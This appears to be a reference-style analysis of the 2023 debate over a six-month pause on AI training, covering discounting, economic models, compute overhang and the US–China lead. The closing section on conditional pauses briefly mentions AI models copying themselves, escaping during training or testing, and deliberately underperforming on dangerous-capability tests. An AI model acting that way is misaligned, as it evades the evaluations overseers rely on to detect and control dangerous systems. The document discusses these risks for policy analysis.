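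He thought none of the four assumptions was overwhelmingly compelling, and that the argument was weak because it depends on all of them together. He challenged the third most. If our descendants would still hold values we could endorse after a million years of cultural and biological change, he asked in effect, why worry so much about giving AI exactly the right ones? Values fragile enough to go wrong in a machine could also drift over a long pause. He remarked that a "brazen acceptance" of the first assumption might have endangered the effective altruism movement. This was presumably an allusion to the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by one of the movement's largest donors.

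The objection about drifting values is a good one against a million-year pause but has almost no force against a six-month one. For a short pause, the fourth assumption matters most, and a very small change to it is enough to alter the result. Suppose that value in each year counts 1 per cent less than in the year before. The whole future is then worth only about a hundred times the first year, however many galaxies it contains. A one-year delay loses about 1 per cent of that, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies one year of delay instead of 10 million. A six-month delay must reduce risk by half a point to be worthwhile, compared with a twenty-millionth of a point without discounting (this reference's calculation, which treats the time spent waiting as worthless and so somewhat overstates the loss from delay).

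Half a point is close to the 0.375 points from counting deaths, partly by chance and partly because both methods give little weight to anyone beyond the next century or so. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether to discount future lives, and a participant in the Forum debate could hold either view in good faith.

A commenter under Aaronson's post did not accept that philosophers should decide. The commenter thought that existing people matter more than potential future generations, and suspected that this was a common view. The commenter wrote that any policy based on the interests of the far future would need the backing of democratic votes, preferably worldwide.

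### Jones's trade between growth and extinction

To balance Bostrom's argument, Barnett cited a new paper by Jones, which he summarized as suggesting that a surprisingly high existential risk "may be acceptable in exchange for hastening the arrival of AI". Jones presented the model on 26 May 2023, two months after the letter, according to Markus' Academy (2025), a lecture series for economists. A draft dated 12 September was circulating a week before Barnett's post went up. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), the final version, appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*.

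Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of running it makes consumption grow at a rate *g* and carries a risk *δ* of ending the world. After *T* years, consumption is e^(*gT*) times its starting level, and the chance that the world has survived is e^(−*δT*). The planner multiplies that chance by the well-being people get from their consumption, counts death as zero, and picks the *T* that makes the product largest. The answer is to keep going as long as

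*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is what another year of AI puts at risk, and the right side is what it adds. For the average American *v* is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar adds less and less to a life that has more and more in it to lose. Sooner or later, more growth is no longer worth the danger.

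In Jones's main example, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year and the annual risk of extinction is 1 per cent. The planner should then stop using AI when *v*, the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, reaches 10. How rich people are at that point depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as they get richer.

Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. *v* then rises by 1 each time consumption grows by a factor of about 2.7. Raising *v* from 6 to 10 takes four such steps, which make people 55 times richer. At 10 per cent annual growth this takes 40 years, and humanity has a 67 per cent chance of surviving that long, so the planner accepts a one-in-three risk of extinction.

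Well-being levels off faster if what economists call risk aversion is 2 rather than 1, the logarithmic case. It then has a ceiling, however high consumption rises. If today's consumption is 1, *v* equals 7 times consumption, minus 1, and it reaches 10 when consumption is 1.57. The planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 per cent risk.

If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the planner should never switch the AI on under either assumption, because 2 per cent times 6 is 12 per cent, which is more than 10 per cent.

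The arithmetic is right, but Jones described the two risk rates as "completely made up" and said they were meant to illustrate the trade-off. Barnett's summary fits the logarithmic case but not the others. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which presents a later model, also finds that the choice of curve matters more than the promised growth. When risk aversion is above 1, the model's planner tolerates very little existential risk, however much AI speeds up the economy.

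Jones found one large exception. When AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes, even his cautious planners will accept large risks of extinction. Extra money matters less to people as they get richer, but extra years of life do not lose value in the same way, and Jones notes that they are "in the same units" as that risk. Barnett's case therefore depends more on medical advances than on prosperity.

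The model also implies that rich and poor people should disagree about how long to run the AI, even if they have the same preferences. With a risk aversion of 2 and an annual risk of 2 per cent, the average American would want no AI at all. Someone with the same preferences but half the consumption has a *v* of only 2.5 and would want to run the AI for more than five years, accepting a total risk of about 10 per cent (this reference's calculation from Jones's formula).

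The simple model, though, has a serious gap for the debate over a pause, because it leaves out the option of waiting. Growth and risk all arrive at once, the planner chooses only how much AI to use, and time spent on safety never lowers the annual risk, whereas supporters of a pause think it would. The one-in-three and 4 per cent figures therefore describe the risk the planner would accept to get AI's benefits at all, not to get them six months sooner.

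Houlden tried to fill this gap in 2024 with *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, whose model allows a pause to improve safety. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code that produced his table of optimal pauses. The code had returned pauses that were only locally optimal, and the corrected version finds that a pause is worthwhile in some cases.

### Aaronson's two figures of 2 per cent

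Shortly before the letter appeared, Aaronson wrote that he might accept a probability of existential catastrophe from AI as high as 2 per cent in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He called this probability his "Faust parameter".

Readers took Aaronson's 2 per cent figure for his estimate of the danger, and Mowshowitz asked him why it was so low. Aaronson replied in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he had never offered it as an estimate. He then estimated the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction, also at about 2 per cent. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity, so he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution". He put the probability of an existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century much higher than 2 per cent, and he expected AI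 to be involved somehow in whatever happened.

Aaronson later explained the estimate with a joke in *On being wrong about AI*. He claimed to have taken the geometric mean of about 50 per cent, which his friends who feared AI would consider sane, and about 0.1 per cent, which his other friends would. The geometric mean is the square root of the two numbers' product, here 2.2 per cent, so his arithmetic is correct.

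The tolerance and the estimate measure different things, and it would be a mistake to quote either as a case against a six-month pause. Like Jones's planner, Aaronson's Faust accepts risk to gain something he would otherwise never have, whereas a pause would only delay it. If he would have 40 years to enjoy the answers, getting them six months earlier adds an eightieth to that time, and an eightieth of 2 points is 0.025 points (this reference's calculation). A pause would have to remove only that much risk to be worthwhile for him, which is less than a tenth of the reduction that the full count of deaths requires.

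Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds that building superintelligence at once, rather than never, raises the average life expectancy of people now alive unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97 per cent. If waiting can make AI safer, the best delay ranges from nothing to a few years for most of the values he tries, and is longer if the danger starts out very high and safety research is slow. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the paper's support for acceleration abhorrent. Bostrom cautions in the forum version that he set aside the perspective of reducing existential risk for its own sake, which he had used to reach his 2003 figure of 10 million years.

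## Belrose's calculation of the hardware jump after a pause

Nora Belrose's calculation in the Forum debate concerned the effects of ending a pause, not the deaths and lost growth caused by the delay itself. She expected that chips would keep improving while governments banned large training runs, and that lifting the ban would let developers use years of hardware progress at once.

### From chip prices to a sudden jump

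Belrose started from the premise that a realistic pause would not stop companies from designing better chips. Neither FLI's letter nor the proposal from the campaign group PauseAI would have done so. She thought governments would find chip research much harder to ban, because the graphics processors (GPUs) that train AI models are also used in consumer electronics and have many commercial and scientific uses.

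She then assumed that the price-performance of GPUs, meaning the computing speed a dollar buys, would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it had between 2006 and 2021. After a ten-year pause the same money would buy 16 times as much computing, and after twenty years 256 times as much. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole gain immediately to train stronger models.

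Finally, Belrose attributed almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI to "fast takeoff", in which AI systems become much more capable in abrupt steps. When progress is gradual, researchers can use tested models to help check slightly stronger ones, but after a large jump they might get only one attempt. She concluded that unless governments carried out a pause perfectly, the overhang would probably add more risk than the extra safety research removed.

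The exponents are right. At one doubling every 2.5 years, ten years allow four doublings, a factor of 16, and twenty years allow eight, a factor of 256. The doubling time matches the estimate in *Trends in GPU price-performance*, a study of 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. The study also gives separate rates for the top GPUs and for those that researchers typically used for machine learning. The table extends all three rates, and the multiples other than 16 and 256 are this reference's calculations.

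| GPUs, 2006–2021 | Doubling time | Gain in six months | Gain in ten years | Gain in twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 2.5 years | 1.15 times | 16 times | 256 times |
| Top models | 2.95 years | 1.12 times | 10 times | 110 times |
| Models used for machine learning | 2.07 years | 1.18 times | 28 times | 810 times |

Belrose could have defended using the machine learning rate, which gives a larger jump than the rate she used. But the length of the pause affects the size of the jump far more than the choice of rate does.

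### The same rates over six months

Belrose calculated the jump only for pauses of ten and twenty years, but in *Pause For Thought* Alexander expected "one giant jump" even after the six-month pause the letter proposed.

At Belrose's rate, six months is a fifth of a doubling, and two to the power of one fifth is 1.15, so developers could buy 15 per cent more computing for the same money after the pause.

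Better training methods would add to this. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that in computer vision, the compute needed for a given result halves every nine months. Barnett used the same rates for hardware and algorithms in his own post. At the nine-month rate, six months of better methods have the same effect as 1.59 times as much compute. Multiplying this by the hardware gain gives 1.82 (this reference's calculation, as are the comparisons that follow).

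Alexander's "giant jump" would have been smaller than an ordinary step from one leading model to the next. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, with about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 67 times as much, or about six doublings. The jump after a six-month pause would be less than one doubling. Even this comparison overstates the jump's relative size, because the jump includes better methods and the factor of 67 does not. If methods improved at Erdil and Besiroglu's rate over the roughly 28 months between OpenAI's publication of GPT-3 and the end of GPT-4's training, the full step, including better methods, was closer to 600 times, or nine doublings. Epoch estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced nine months after GPT-4 with no pause in force, used 2.4 times GPT-4's compute.

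If only hardware improved, a pause would have to last about fifteen years to produce a jump as large as the 67-fold one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Belrose's figure for a ten-year pause is smaller than that and her figure for a twenty-year pause is larger, so her argument applies to pauses measured in decades. If algorithms improved too, three and a half years would be enough.

Whether gains from better training methods accumulate during the pause depends on how the ban defines power. Under a fixed limit on training compute, labs can use each new method right away to train stronger models within the limit. Those gains arrive gradually, leaving only the hardware gain of 1.15 for the end of the pause. If the ban covers any model that performs better than GPT-4, however it was trained, both gains build up unused.

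Algorithms might also improve more slowly without large runs. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman noted that some improvements become possible, or worthwhile, only at larger scales. He also doubted that labs would make up for the slowdown by moving staff from scaling to algorithms, since he did not think the two kinds of work were that interchangeable. If algorithmic progress ran at half speed, the combined jump after six months would be 1.45 times instead of 1.82.

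### How much of the lost ground labs would recover

Stein-Perlman described two simple models of what happens after a pause. In the first, progress follows an underlying curve, and a lab that pauses returns to that curve as soon as it is allowed to, which produces the full jump. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so the lab stays behind by the length of the pause and there is no jump. He thought the truth was somewhere between the two but did not know where.

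The models also have opposite implications for delay. If labs immediately recover a share *k* of the progress they missed in six months, the jump is 1.82 to the power *k* and the remaining delay is 6 × (1 − *k*) months. Full recovery gives a jump of 1.82 times and no lasting delay, while half recovery gives a jump of 1.35 times and a three-month delay (this reference's calculation). An opponent of the pause who counts the whole overhang therefore can't also count the lives lost to a full six-month delay. Counting six extra months for safety research, as a supporter might, requires assuming that labs don't catch up at all.

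There is an exception if advanced AI would otherwise have arrived during the pause. *Against argument from overhang risk*, an essay drafted in August 2023, points out that the pause then delays its arrival however fast the labs catch up afterwards. This matters a great deal for a twenty-year pause but hardly at all for a six-month pause in 2023.

Stein-Perlman gave several reasons to expect that labs would not fully catch up after a pause. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the lab had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. New models also bring in revenue, investment, staff and data, and AI tools speed up research. A pause would interrupt all of these. To test the catch-up model, he asked how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of that size in 2018. In the comments under Belrose's post, he asked why nobody had yet spent a billion dollars on a training run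 if the price of computing was holding labs back. If the limit was experience, engineering or the supply of chips, cheaper computing would not produce an equally large jump.

In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for a comparable effect and summed up the answer as "No." He later reported in the discussion that total naval tonnage seemed to show an overhang between the world wars for the United States, and perhaps for Italy, but not for the other great powers. The American case is hard to interpret because a country that expects a war builds more ships whether or not it has a backlog.

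One reader replied that many technologies advance through research on the technology itself, which stops during a pause, whereas AI may depend mainly on computing power, which keeps getting cheaper. This is a good reason not to rely heavily on Heninger's result. It also raises again the question Stein-Perlman could not answer, which is how far computing power alone determines what a lab can build.

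Belrose's argument is also hard to reconcile with her own forecast. She expected a pause to cover only some countries, and AI to improve somewhat more slowly elsewhere. Developers outside the pause would use better chips as they came out, so the world's best models would keep advancing in steps. Labs returning from the pause would still jump, but towards a level that others had already reached and studied. A worldwide pause would produce the largest overhang, but she considered one very unlikely.

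### Whether chips would keep improving

A chip maker that loses some of its largest customers has less reason to invest. *Against argument from overhang risk* predicts that a pause would reduce spending on chip research, chip factories, data centres and AI research, and that fewer people would enter the field. Some of this work must be done in sequence, so a lab could not complete it all at once when the pause ended. The essay cites the chip shortage of the time as strong evidence against a sharp jump after a pause. Its author later told a commenter that manufacturers had been cautious even during a boom and might be more cautious if their largest customers bought less.

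A commenter called Logan took the other side and gave the largest numbers in the dispute. Logan wrote that Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card was four times as good as the 3090 at running AI models. If Nvidia released three more generations during a three-year pause, the same money would buy 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, times as much computing. Logan assumed that algorithms would improve by at least as much, which raises the factor to 4,096. If labs also doubled their spending every year, the total would be eight times larger, or about 32,000.

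The multiplication is correct, but the inputs are much too high. Nvidia released the 3090 in September 2020, the 4090 in October 2022 and the 5090 in January 2025, so three generations take more than six years. At Belrose's rate, hardware improves by a factor of 2.3 in three years, not 64. At Erdil and Besiroglu's rate, algorithms improve by a factor of 16. With Logan's factor of eight for spending, the total falls from about 32,000 to about 300 (this reference's calculation). That is still a large jump, about half the 600-fold step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 when better methods are included.

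The essay's author questioned whether labs would keep raising the amount they were willing to spend throughout a pause, especially a ten-year one. Logan replied that Nvidia also sold cards for video games, and that people would want more chips to run existing models. Another commenter thought that existing commitments would keep chip research going for a few years before any cut took effect.

These replies are convincing for a short pause. Six months is too little time to change a chip design that engineers started years before, so the hardware gain of 1.15 should stand. The objection is strongest against the long pauses to which Belrose's large figures apply, because falling demand over ten or twenty years could change the result considerably.

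Some evidence suggests that investment responds quickly to interest in AI. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips rose from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $7.7 billion in the second, in 2025 dollars. Spending could presumably also fall quickly. However, these totals include chips for running models as well as for training them.

Demand for running models also weakens the case for a jump. Belrose argued that existing models would become more powerful during a pause, because cheaper hardware lets them try many ideas, compare them and check their own work. Stein-Perlman agreed, but pointed out that people would use those gains as they arrived. The gains would therefore come steadily throughout the pause and add little to a jump at the end.

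### Ending a pause without a jump

Several people replied to Belrose that an indefinite pause would never end, so it could not release an overhang. Manheim told her that nobody was proposing to stop temporarily and then remove all limits, though he agreed that this would make a fast takeoff more likely. He was right about the Forum debate, but FLI's letter did ask for a temporary stop and said little about how to end it. Belrose answered that a stop-gap measure is temporary by definition, and that calling it a step towards a global agreement does not ensure that the agreement follows.

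Another commenter called a fixed time limit unrealistic and asked when any international treaty or moratorium had ever had an expiry date. The main limits in the naval treaties between the wars lapsed at the end of 1936, which is why historians of the period can look for an overhang.

A ban with no expiry date can also end. Stein-Perlman wrote that a government might change its mind, a court might find the policy illegal, or a rival country's progress might cause alarm in a "Sputnik moment". He thought a sudden end was plausible but far from inevitable, and advised anyone designing a limit on training compute to plan for what happens after it ends.

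Belrose doubted that a gradual exit would remove the problem, correctly noting that developers would still gain access to better hardware faster than they would have without a pause. If governments lifted a ten-year pause over the following five years, then at Belrose's rate developers would absorb the accumulated factor of 16 and a further factor of 4 from chips that improved during the exit. That is a factor of 64 over five years, or about 2.3 times a year, compared with 1.3 times from hardware progress alone (this reference's calculation). But Logan put the growth of the largest training runs, including higher spending, at about 3 times a year without any pause. A five-year exit would therefore keep the hardware gain below a pace the industry had already sustained, although higher spending after the pause could still push total growth above it.

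Belrose's political objection was stronger. She expected progress in other countries to put pressure on governments to end the pause quickly, and she thought the timing would become a partisan fight that had little to do with the state of safety research.

Stein-Perlman proposed avoiding the problem by setting a high ceiling on training compute and raising it on a schedule. For illustration, he supposed that dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in 2030, from a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP. He accepted many of Belrose's objections to a ceiling of 10²³ FLOP, well below the compute used for GPT-4, but thought they would not apply to a ceiling of 10²⁸. Since nobody knows the dangerous level in advance, he suggested a ceiling of around 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 that would double every year.

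By 2030 that ceiling would have reached about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a factor of 78 below the dangerous run in his example. If the ceiling kept doubling every year and algorithms kept halving the compute required every nine months, the ceiling would reach the required compute after about 2.7 years (this reference's calculation). The policy would therefore delay the run by under three years, without a sudden jump in compute. Its weakness is that the ceiling rises on schedule whether or not safety research has made progress.

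Belrose considered a general slowdown more reasonable than a moratorium and harder to argue against. She thought the overhang would still be a concern under a slowdown, but a less acute one.

### How dangerous a jump would be

The factor by which compute increases is a poor measure of danger. Belrose noted that neural network performance improves as a power law in training compute, with sharply diminishing returns, and used this as evidence that progress is gradual by default. The same law limits the effect of an overhang. If a model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, which is close to early estimates for language models, a 1.8-fold increase in compute lowers the error by 3 per cent, a 16-fold increase by 13 per cent, and a 256-fold increase by 24 per cent (this reference's calculation).

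A small percentage reduction in error can accompany a large gain in ability. By the same formula, the 67-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 lowered the error by only 19 per cent, yet GPT-4 could do many things that GPT-3 could not. A 16-fold jump would produce about two-thirds of that change, which is enough to take seriously. A change of 3 per cent is about what one would expect from a routine update.

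The danger depends even more on where the jump starts. If Hubinger was right that developers could scale up at least 100-fold from 2023 levels before endangering the world, a 1.8-fold jump from GPT-4 would stay far inside the safe range. So would the 16-fold hardware gain from a ten-year pause, but not the 256-fold gain from a twenty-year pause. Stein-Perlman made the related point that time is most valuable shortly before dangerous models arrive, when researchers have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of what the dangerous ones will look like, so rushing through that stage would be worse than rushing through an earlier one.

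He also disagreed with Belrose about how to weigh total time against time with powerful models. Because he was more pessimistic about alignment and thought current research would help with later systems, he would have accepted a small overhang in exchange for a moderate delay.

The harm from a jump is even smaller if we use Belrose's own estimate of the danger. In the comments, she put the risk of catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1 to 2 per cent. Even an overhang that doubled this risk would add only 1 to 2 percentage points. If the small jump after a six-month pause raised the risk by a tenth, which is a guess, the harm would be 0.1 to 0.2 points. This harm is part of *h*, the harm from side effects in the opening section's inequality. It equals the loss from about two or three months of actual delay if we count every death that AI might prevent against the pause. A higher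 starting risk than Belrose's would give a proportionally larger figure. She ranked the overhang second among the harms of a successfully enforced global pause, behind the risk of permanent tyranny.

### The calculation with newer rates

AI chips have improved faster since 2023 than Belrose assumed. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by about 49 per cent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, hardware would improve by a factor of 1.22 in six months, 54 in ten years and 2,900 in twenty (this reference's calculation). If the faster rate lasts, her long-run figures are too low.

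The three-year average may not be a reliable guide, since the period is short and the growth came in spurts. Price-performance was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as most new spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A six-month pause during the flat stretch would have created almost no hardware overhang, while one that ended just as a new generation arrived would have created much more than the average.

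Estimates also differ because they measure different things. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) puts the doubling time for the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 1.44 years for calculations with 16-bit numbers and 1.69 years for 32-bit numbers. At those rates, speed per chip, rather than per dollar, rises by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3 in six months. The study criticises "Huang's law", a popular, much faster estimate, for measuring newer chips on less precise arithmetic than older ones. Chips can't gain speed this way for much longer, because there are few digits left to drop.

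The uncertainty is wider for algorithms. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Dividing by Epoch's yearly hardware gain leaves a factor of 3.4 to 6.7. This is an upper limit on algorithmic progress because competition between sellers also lowers prices. It also applies to running models rather than training them.

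Growth in training compute is no easier to estimate. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 about two years after GPT-4, and estimates of its training compute range from 3 to 24 times GPT-4's, which implies growth of 1.7 to 4.9 times a year. GPT-5 then used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

| Source of growth | Earlier rate | Gain in six months | Newer rate | Gain in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, per dollar | Doubling every 2.5 years | 1.15 times | 49% a year | 1.22 times |
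| Algorithms | Halving of compute every nine months | 1.59 times | At most 3.4 to 6.7 times a year | At most 1.8 to 2.6 times |
| Chips and algorithms | Product of the two | 1.82 times | At most 5 to 10 times a year | At most 2.2 to 3.2 times |
| Largest training runs, including spending | 3 times a year | 1.7 times | 1.7 to 4.9 times a year | 1.3 to 2.2 times |

The six-month gains are this reference's calculations. The last row already includes gains from better chips, so it should be multiplied only by the row for algorithms. Combining the highest newer figures gives a 5.7-fold jump, assuming that spending kept growing through the pause and that labs caught up completely. That is about two and a half doublings, compared with nine for the full step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

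A pause could slow much of the recent growth in computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, compared with a 49 per cent gain per dollar. Buyers must have made up most of the difference by spending more. *Data Insights* also reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times, which supports Belrose's claim that existing models would become more useful during a pause. But people would see that improvement month by month during the pause, rather than all at once when it ended.

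## When to pause, and how much lead there was to spend

A six-month pause would have produced only a small jump in computing power, but it could have let less careful rivals catch up. Supporters of a surgical pause want the leading labs to save their lead over those rivals and use it to pause just before AI becomes dangerous. The size of that lead was hard to know, and 2023 estimates of how far China trailed the United States ranged from two months to three years or more.

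### How far behind China was in 2023

The Future of Life Institute told critics that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but did not estimate how far behind they were. In *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*, Prakash (2023) reported that Schmidt opposed the pause because it would "simply benefit China". According to Fortune (2023), Schmidt and Marc Andreessen argued that a pause would help China close the gap and make a more authoritarian kind of AI possible.

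FLI and Schmidt could both be right. A developer who keeps working gains on a leader who pauses, but overtakes them only if the lead is shorter than the pause.

The smallest estimate came from Robin Li, founder of the Chinese search company Baidu, which launched its chatbot Ernie Bot two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. He put the gap between Ernie Bot and ChatGPT at "maybe two months at most". The China Project's *How good is Ernie, China's answer to ChatGPT?* quoted him and added that a six-month pause might be all Baidu needed to catch up.

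The largest estimate of the American lead came from Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023), in the Foreign Affairs article *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*. Chinese researchers had told them that the country's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones, and perhaps more. They were unimpressed by Ernie Bot, which Baidu had launched with prerecorded examples and which made mistakes in basic arithmetic and translation.

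Jeffrey Ding, one of the three, also had an estimate based on test results. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview from that June, he said Chinese labs had needed one and a half to two years to match GPT-3 on benchmarks.

In October, seven months after GPT-4's release, Li announced that Baidu's new model, Ernie 4.0, had caught up with GPT-4 (Fortune, 2023).

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
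|---|---|---|
| Li, spring 2023 | Ernie Bot and ChatGPT, in his own opinion | Two months at most |
| Li, October 2023 | Release dates of GPT-4 and Ernie 4.0, if the two were equally good | Seven months |
| Ding | Release of GPT-3 and of Chinese models with similar test scores | 18 to 24 months |
| Toner, Xiao and Ding | Best American and Chinese models, in the opinion of Chinese researchers | At least two or three years |

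Li had an obvious interest in the gap being small. Ding's estimate has the best evidence, but it describes how long China took to match a model from 2020, and the gap could have changed by 2023. The researchers' opinion is more recent but less exact, and Toner and her co-authors did not say how many people they asked.

Release dates can also mislead. OpenAI tested its model for six months or more before release, so even if Li's October claim was true, Baidu may have finished training a comparable model 13 months or more after OpenAI did, depending on how long Baidu spent on its own tests (this reference's calculation). A pause on training uses up the lead in training, so that gap is more relevant than the one between release dates.

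China seems most likely to have lagged by a year or more, which makes FLI's assurance that China would not catch up reasonable for 2023. But the assurance did not rule out a smaller lead, and Schmidt could reply that this is itself a loss.

### Subtracting the pause from the lead

In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander imagined that the West was about to create dangerous AI and that China was two years behind. The best pause would then last 1.9999 years, giving safety researchers as much time as possible while the West still finished first. Taken literally, that figure leaves the West 53 minutes ahead. Alexander knew that nobody could measure a lead that precisely or be sure when AI was about to become dangerous, and he reported that supporters of the idea advised being very conservative about both.

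The table shows how much lead would be left after a six-month pause under three assumptions. In the first column of results, the leaders lose the full six months and their rivals continue at full speed. In the second, rivals work at half speed during the pause. In the third, the pause delays the leaders by only a month and a half, the upper end of this reference's estimate for the letter's pause. The last column gives the longest pause that would leave a three-month safety margin if rivals continued at full speed. All the figures are this reference's own.

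| Lead at the start | Left after full delay | Left if rivals slow to half speed | Left if the delay is 1.5 months | Longest pause with a three-month margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | Rivals lead by three months | None | 1.5 months | None |
| One year | Six months | Nine months | 10.5 months | Nine months |
| Two years | 18 months | 21 months | 22.5 months | 21 months |

If the leaders slowed down, rivals might too, because they learn from the leaders' work. Toner, Xiao and Ding compared Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the slipstream of those ahead. They expected Chinese labs to slow down if innovation slowed elsewhere, because the labs relied heavily on reproducing and adjusting research published abroad. The labs also depended on American hardware. Of the Chinese language models whose chips Toner, Xiao and Ding could identify, 17 used Nvidia chips and three used Chinese-made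 ones.

Followers gain less from copying the leaders as they catch up. Ding had reviewed 26 models and found nothing in China like InstructGPT, the method of training on human feedback that turned GPT-3 into something closer to ChatGPT. A lab that far behind has a lot to copy, and could keep copying during a pause because GPT-4 and the published research would still be available. The assumption that followers would move at half speed is therefore generous for the first six months of a pause, and more plausible once they have used up what the leaders had already published.

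Low pass-through weakens the arguments of both sides. If the letter's pause hardly delayed American labs, it would have added little time for safety and barely reduced their lead. Schmidt's objection depends on the pause delaying them substantially.

OpenAI also had a closer rival than China in Google. Alexander noted that a single leading lab could in theory do a surgical pause alone, and that OpenAI and an earlier version of Google DeepMind had promised something of the kind, "with varying levels of believability". But a lab that pauses alone is limited by its lead over its nearest competitor, in any country. Google announced Gemini Ultra nine months after OpenAI released GPT-4. If OpenAI had kept three months of that lead as a margin, it could have paused alone for about six months, regardless of China's progress (this reference's calculation).

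### The gap in 2026

More recent estimates put China much closer, though they vary. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at roughly two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. The gap narrowed while the United States was tightening chip export controls. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, were Chinese. Asia Society attributes their popularity to low prices and demand for capable open-source models, so it doesn't show that they are close to the frontier.

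Chinese developers were less confident. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Justin Lin, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, saw less than a 20 per cent chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI warned that the gap might be growing, even though recent open-source releases suggested otherwise. Executives at the same conference estimated that American computing infrastructure was 10 to 100 times larger than China's.

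If capacity keeps growing 2.6 times a year, the worldwide rate Epoch AI found, it would grow tenfold in about two and a half years and a hundredfold in nearly five (this reference's calculation). America's lead is thus several years by this measure, but two or three months by another. Lin's forecast is consistent with both, because a country can stay a few months behind the leader for years without overtaking it.

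The short figure matters more at the start of a pause, and the long one matters more later. If the best Chinese models are three months behind, a six-month unilateral halt in the United States would let them catch up and overtake. But American labs would resume with far more hardware, and if they kept building data centres during the pause, they could probably regain the lead. Regaining it later would do little to reassure anyone who thinks the first lab to build a dangerous system decides what happens next.

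### A pause that starts when a model fails a test

A surgical pause also depends on knowing when dangerous AI is close. To find out, the anonymous lab researcher in the Forum debate proposed a conditional pause, in which regulators would test each model for dangerous abilities. A developer whose model crossed a set threshold would have to stop improving it until there was good evidence that the danger would not materialise.

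The researcher's example was a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. ARC Evals tested models for this with a set of 12 tasks. A rule might require a pause once a model could complete ten of them, or once it could do 80 per cent of the necessary steps with 80 per cent reliability.

The researcher thought such a rule was clearly better than a ban on anything above GPT-4, mainly because safety researchers would have stronger models to study when the pause began. The pause might also last longer, since clearer evidence of danger would increase the will to stop. In the meantime, people would learn from using the models, especially about misuse. More people would support the rule, because nobody would have to give up what they are already doing, and most people can agree not to build a system that is shown to be very dangerous.

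The researcher also argued that a fixed limit on training compute would become too loose over time, and estimated that the minimum resources needed to destroy the world fell by half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) each year. To match that decline, a limit set at GPT-4's training compute would have to fall to GPT-3's in less than four years (this reference's calculation). Regulators would then be banning the training of models that companies had been selling since 2020.

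The researcher conceded that an unconditional pause is harder to game, carries less risk of starting too late, and is easier to explain to the public, who would take in only about five words.

That last point was the main objection in the comments. One commenter agreed that the best time to pause is the last moment when development is still safe, but did not see why it had not already come. The commenter put the chance of transformative AI within three years at 34 per cent and expected the final stage of development to be short.

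The commenter expressed this through the FLOP gap, which the researcher Tom Davidson uses to estimate how suddenly AI might take off. The gap is the increase in effective training compute between AI that could do 20 per cent of all cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them. The commenter was 70 per cent confident that it was between 0.5 and 2.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of 3 to 300, mainly because human brains are not much larger than those of chimpanzees, yet humans can do vastly more.

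At Colbourn's growth rate of 10.5 times a year, developers would cross a gap of 0.5 orders of magnitude in six months and a gap of 2.5 orders in about two and a half years. The full step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, including better methods, was about 600-fold, or 2.8 orders of magnitude. A lab that took another step of that size could cross the gap from one model to the next (this reference's calculations). Testing only finished models would then be too late, so developers would have to test during training as well.

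The researcher replied that the size of the gap did not matter, because the tests would stop development well before AI could do a fifth of all tasks. The rule could fail only if a model escaped during training or testing, or deliberately did badly on the tests, before any model had openly passed 10 of the 12. The researcher considered the chance of that negligible.

The commenter also worried about what others would do after a model failed. If regulators then banned training runs with more than a fifth of that model's compute, and better methods kept halving the compute needed every nine months, someone could build an equally capable model within the limit after 21 months (this reference's calculation). The researcher proposed to keep testing the strongest models during the pause and tighten the limit as needed, and pointed out that unconditional pauses have the same weakness. They ended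 up roughly agreeing about what to do. The commenter would probably accept a well-designed conditional pause, and saw its smaller safety margin as the main difference.

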